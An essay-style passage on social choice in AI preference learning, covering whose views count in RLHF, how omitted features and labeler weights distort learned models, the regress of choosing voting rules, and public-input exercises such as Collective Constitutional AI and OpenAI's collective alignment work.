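Baum argues that neither benefit is fully achieved, because society has many possible collective views, depending on whose views count (standing), how they are identified (measurement) and how they are combined (aggregation). Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because it must be told whom to consult before it can consult anyone.

The table applies his division to learned preference models.

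| Decision | Baum's group | An effect it can have |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives answers | Standing | People outside the labeling pool have no influence |
| Which options they compare | Measurement | Red overtakes blue once green makes up over a fifth of the draws |
| What form an answer can take | Measurement | A forced choice records indecision as a preference |
| Which features the model uses | Measurement | The model can't represent preferences about anything else |
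| Which class of model to fit | Measurement and aggregation | A limited model can reverse a preference that everybody shares |
| Which loss to use, and how to prepare the labels | Aggregation | The logistic loss follows Borda on individual judgments and Copeland on majority labels |
| How much each person's answers count | Standing and aggregation | A group with a tiny weight has almost no say |

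Baum's groups overlap in a learned model. Giving someone's answers zero weight is the same as not asking them. Leaving out the only feature they care about has much the same effect, although they are still listed as a participant.

Some questions about standing are hard for any system, such as how to represent children and future generations. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks parents will protect many of their children's interests, but people born centuries from now have no such representatives. Standing can also depend by accident on where the data come from. If a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its passengers, nobody else has a say, although a study Baum cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent.

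In RLHF, the annotators the developer hires have standing, meaning that their preferences count, but the way their labels are processed can reduce it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that someone could bias the result without touching the system by changing the society it consults, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide.

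### A missing feature

The effect of leaving out a feature is easy to underestimate. Wojtowicz and colleagues list seven features that describe each possible recipient in the food charity's data: its size, its distance, its most recent donation, its total donations, and the income, poverty and food access of its area. Refrigeration isn't on the list. The charity may well check for it separately, but suppose that it doesn't and that some voters care about it.

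Let n be 1 if a pantry is in a poor area and 0 if it is in a richer one. Let f be 1 if it has a refrigerator and 0 if it doesn't. Three voters value a pantry at n + 3f and two value it at 2n. All five choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the charity fits a separate model to each voter using only n.

If only the pantries in richer areas have refrigerators, the three voters usually choose the richer area. Their models give n a weight of −2, which implies that these voters dislike giving to poor areas. The other two voters' models give it +2. Then a donation arrives, and both candidate pantries have refrigerators.

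| Refrigerators in the training questions | Case to decide | Voters' real preferences | Models' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in richer areas | Both pantries have one | Poor area, 5 to 0 | Richer area, 3 to 2 |
| Equally common in both areas | Only the pantry in the richer area has one | Richer area, 3 to 2 | Poor area, 5 to 0 |

The top row reverses a unanimous preference. Changing the voting rule doesn't help. The average of the five weights is −0.4, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers gives about −0.3, so both favour the richer area. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the models predict well on questions like the ones they learned from.

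In the bottom row, the charity asks better questions but still omits the feature. All five weights are now positive, and the models treat the voters' concern about refrigerators as noise. Food that needs refrigeration then goes to a pantry that can't store it, against the wishes of three voters in five.

Each added feature takes more answers to learn, so including every feature anyone might care about isn't a complete solution. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried adding the square of each feature, which lets the value a person places on the feature level off as it increases. With about 480 comparisons per person on kidney allocation, the share of correct predictions rose from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent. With 45 per person at the food charity, it fell from 79.5 to 77.6 per cent.

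A feature list can also include too much. The kidney data describe each patient by five features, including obesity and weekly working hours, and many people would say that an allocation rule should ignore how many hours someone works. Once the feature is included, however, the model learns a weight for it from everyone who reacts to it. Flanigan and Si propose eliciting people's priorities directly. Similarly, asking people what should matter before fixing the list would catch some features that don't belong and some that are missing.

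### Weights tied to individuals

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out how far a developer can steer a model just by choosing how often each person answers each question. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that data are unlimited. The developer fits one pooled model, as in ordinary RLHF.

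Suppose Kofi and Lena are the only labelers, and the developer wants the model to reflect the average of their utilities. Each number below is the first answer's utility minus the second's.

| | Kofi's lead | Lena's lead | Average lead | Share of answers that must come from Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 30% |

On question 1, Kofi picks the first answer 88 per cent of the time and Lena picks it 27 per cent of the time. If each supplies half the labels, the first answer wins 57 per cent of the time and the model learns a lead of 0.3. If Kofi supplies 58 per cent of the labels, the first answer wins 62 per cent of the time and the model learns the true average of 0.5. The shares needed to learn the true average have to differ between questions because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences more than weak ones.

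In general, the developer can obtain any model whose lead on every question is between the smallest and largest leads among the labelers. These models include every weighted average of the labelers' preferences, from weighting all labelers equally to using only one labeler's views.

Anonymous data take away most of the developer's control over the compromise, but not all of it. If everyone has the same weight on every question, the population determines the share of people choosing each answer, and at most one model can reproduce all those shares. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of questions can't change the result, but this holds only if some model fits the shares exactly. When none does, the mix still matters, as it did when the frequency of green decided between red and blue.

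A developer could use individual weights to undo the distortions of pooled training, or to favour people who share the company's views. An outsider who saw only the loss function and the pooled labels couldn't tell which had happened. The method is also less practical than it sounds, because the developer needs to know Kofi's and Lena's utilities to calculate the 58 per cent. Any error in these utilities, including a wrong assumption about their common unit, carries over into the weights.

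Developers can derive the weights from a stated aim instead of choosing them directly. For example, they can require that nobody be worse off than if the model picked answers at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under this floor maximises a weighted total of people's benefits, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers. Some annotators did worse than random both under ordinary RLHF and when the model simply maximised total benefit. The floor protected them but somewhat lowered the average benefit.

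They acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but don't say who that should be. They add that ordinary RLHF already gives people different weights, depending on who happens to enter the labeling pool.

### The regress

Letting the public choose the specification seems like the natural solution, but it invites a well-known objection:

1. A group decision is fair only if the specification behind it is fair.
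2. Reasonable specifications lead to different decisions, and people disagree about which one to use.
3. When people disagree about something that affects them all, a fair choice has to be a collective one.
4. Every collective choice needs a rule, and that rule has its own specification: somebody has to say who votes, on what, and how to count.
5. So the group must first choose that specification fairly, which requires another collective choice, and so on without end.

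The argument applies to parliaments as much as to chatbots, so if it is right, no group decision is ever fair. Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote" and gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained suffrage when men voted for it.

His example is also a good reason to doubt the argument. The men's vote excluded half the people it affected, so it fails the third premise, yet hardly anyone now thinks that extending the vote to women was unfair. The strength of the case for equal suffrage made the decision right, whoever took it. A specification can therefore be fair because there are good reasons for it, even without an earlier fair vote. But then the people who write it have to give reasons that others can dispute, and can't defend it by saying that they only counted the answers.

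Other attempts to end the regress do not rely on such reasons. One is to look for a rule that would choose itself. Suppose the five colour voters must first decide between the Borda rule, which elects red, and majority comparison, which elects blue. If they know this, the three supporters of blue vote for majority comparison and the two supporters of red vote for Borda. With only two options, Borda follows the majority, so both rules select majority comparison, and only majority comparison chooses itself.

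Semih Koray proved in 2000 that this success can't be general. Among rules that always pick one winner, treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only dictatorships select themselves against every possible set of rivals, whatever the voters' preferences. They do so because a dictator is always content with a rule that picks the dictator's favourite. Koray's condition is extremely demanding, since a group would normally consider only a few serious rivals. Even so, self-selection is an odd test for a rule, because dictatorship passes it and Borda does not.

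In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied when a voting rule is stable, meaning that the group using it wouldn't vote to replace it. In their model, a group decides whether to change the status quo, and the rule is the number of votes a change needs. They proved that a stable arrangement always exists if the group can use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for amending the rules. If both must use the same threshold, some groups have no stable rule.

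A committee of five illustrates when a voting threshold is stable. Three reformers each favour a proposed change 80 per cent of the time and two cautious members each favour it 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Each member wants decisions to go their way as often as possible, and the committee uses the same threshold for all votes, including votes to change the threshold. At a threshold of three, the reformers have enough votes to lower it to two, and they do. At two, the cautious members have enough votes to raise it again. Only a threshold of four lasts, because changing it takes four votes and neither cautious member will vote to do so. It lasts because it suits the members who can block its removal, so its stability is not evidence that it is fair.

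A group could also infer its rule from decisions it has already made. In 2024, Kanad Pardeshi and colleagues studied how to do this for rules that rank outcomes by a power mean of people's utilities,

M(u) = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The number p controls how much the rule favours the badly off. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the same ranking as Nash welfare, and for very negative p it depends almost entirely on the worst-off person. Suppose a hospital board chose utilities of 4 and 4 for two patients over utilities of 1 and 9. The two outcomes tie when p is one half, so the board's choice implies a lower p. Each further decision narrows the range of possible values, and Pardeshi and colleagues proved that a moderate number of decisions is enough to learn the rule, even if some are inconsistent.

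Learning a rule from a board's past decisions is useful for finding out what principle the board has been following, which its members may not know themselves. It doesn't end the regress, because somebody has to choose which past decisions to learn from, and the method gives authority to whoever made them. If the board undervalued some patients for decades, the learned rule will undervalue them too. The method also needs comparable utilities as input.

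Agreement on procedure is more promising. People who want different outcomes may accept the same way of choosing between them, as two friends might agree to toss a coin. If everybody accepts a procedure, any rule that respects unanimity selects it, so they don't need to agree on a rule for choosing it. Agreement is easier before people know whom a procedure favours. The colour voters split three to two over the rule only because they had seen the ballots. Few people could predict how a choice of loss function would affect them, so they may easily agree on one, but they may not understand what they are agreeing to. People who already know that a labeling pool excludes them have no reason to agree to it.

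The remaining option is revisable authority, in which somebody starts with an imperfect specification and the people it affects have a way to change it. This avoids the regress because it doesn't require the first choice to have been fair.

Its weakness is that the people who did badly may be unable to bring about a revision. Women had to wait for men's votes, and the reformers on the committee can never lower a threshold of four. People also need to know what to revise, and the missing refrigerators did not show up in the accuracy figures.

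### Who decides in practice

Most of these decisions currently belong to developers.

| Group | What it usually decides | What others decide for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Labelers, questions, features, model, loss and weights | Little, apart from legal and commercial limits |
| Paid annotators | Individual judgments | Nearly everything else, often including how to judge |
| Stakeholders, as at the food charity | Judgments, and how much each group counts | The form of the model and the voting rule |
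| Sampled members of the public | Judgments, and sometimes suggested principles | The final choice of what to adopt |

Some developers train models on a written list of principles, often called a constitution, instead of relying only on comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views to write the list and then resolve conflicts between the principles.

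Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, let the public write a chatbot's constitution, or list of principles. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, so the average participant voted on only about 3 per cent of them. The organisers kept statements with broad support across the opinion groups that Polis found. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own.

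A research model trained on the public's list of principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products, though in 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Selecting for consensus also left out the hardest questions. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first, so neither position made the list. A model still has to answer questions on which the two conflict, and its answers then depend on its other training, which the company controls.

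OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in four steps, on the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave.

1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts.
2. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
3. Where the rankings differed, researchers or another model proposed changes to the document.
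4. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

Participants agreed with the language model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent agreement is hard to interpret as approval of the Model Spec, because participants never read it. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it might have agreed with people fairly often regardless of what the Model Spec contained.

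OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included revised guidelines on political content. OpenAI accepted political material for a broad audience, but held back on material tailored to particular groups and on erotica. It reasoned that people judging single answers can't see risks such as mass political persuasion. The concern is sensible, but acting on it means that the company decides when to override the public's view. Proposals were also less likely to succeed the higher they stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most basic rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants.

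OpenAI was already running pilot studies of about the same size in February 2025. Its later work has mostly reused the August data. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

### When people reject all the options

In both exercises, the organisers chose the task. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues that ranking options can be a poor way to take part in a decision, however well the system counts the rankings. Its example is school assignment in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm matched children to places so as to satisfy the rankings as efficiently as possible. In 2018, the school board voted to replace the system, partly because schools remained segregated.

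The algorithm worked as intended. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated, because the families' rankings were segregated. Some parents had no car and no school bus, so their child couldn't attend a distant school even if offered a place. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they couldn't express by ranking the existing schools.

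Annotators face a smaller version of the same problem. Someone who must choose between two chatbot answers can't say that both are bad or that the chatbot should have refused. OpenAI's participants had more freedom because they could write their own criteria for a good answer and rate them from −10 to 10. But OpenAI explains in a later post that it didn't show these criteria to anyone else, so other participants couldn't support a new idea.

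One reply is that an organiser can widen the choice by adding a "none of these" option or by letting participants and language models draft alternatives. Robertson and Salehi similarly suggest that families could say how much proximity or language programmes matter to them, vote on the order in which the algorithm prioritises different children, and discuss the system's aims with one another. They still think preference data can build trust where participants have fairly equal power.

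Robertson and Salehi also give an example of inspection making a difference. In 2014, doctoral student Matt Kasman simulated a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulation showed that the change would make access less equal, and officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have such tools too. A developer could offer something similar by letting people vary a reward model's weights or features and see which answers change.

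Giving more people a say in the choice achieves little if nobody has to respond to the result. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper on digital participation, describes the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which had over 52,000 active online participants and produced 49 proposals. The European Parliament endorsed the conference's report, but no clear legislative response followed. Twelve member states had insisted beforehand that the conference create no legal obligations. The white paper contrasts this with Taiwan, where over 4,000 people used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber and legislators turned the results into law.

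### Votes that nobody authorised

Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud object to systems that fill in votes people never cast. As Lequeu and colleagues summarise the objection, such systems attribute preferences to people who haven't expressed them, and so change how decision-makers see those people. Revel and Pénigaud accept predictions as a way to discover where people might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

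The objection holds even if every prediction is correct. A vote indicates what a voter wants and authorises others to act on it. A shop that correctly predicts what a customer will buy still can't charge the customer's card without permission. Likewise, answering the Moral Machine's hypothetical dilemmas isn't voting on how real cars should behave.

People can give a model the authority to represent them by consenting to it. Habermolt's users sign up to have an agent speak for them, and citizens accept that elected representatives will vote on issues that never came up in the campaign. But voters can see how a representative voted and can vote that representative out. Consent to a predictive model needs comparable limits, so people should know which decisions it covers and be able to withdraw it. This is easier to arrange for the food charity's few dozen voters than for a platform with tens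 of thousands of users.

Scale also makes the predictions hard to inspect. In the consultation on the future of Europe that Lequeu and colleagues studied, the average participant cast about 16 votes, so a participant who wanted to check their predicted votes would have to read over 4,000 proposals. The organisers could check summary statistics instead, but these can hide serious errors. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, two groups hold opposite views on two proposals, and a model predicts 50 per cent support for both proposals in both groups. By the usual measures of fairness, the model treats the groups equally, even though it has erased their disagreement.

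Correction works only if people use it, and few of Habermolt's users did. Organisers could make correction easier by showing each person, before the decision takes effect, the few predictions that matter most to the result. They could also publish cast and predicted votes separately, so that everyone can see whether the outcome depends on the predictions.

A platform can avoid most of the objection by using predictions only to decide which proposals each person sees, and counting only the votes people cast. It would still have to correct for who saw each proposal, since showing a proposal mainly to likely supporters would inflate its approval rate.
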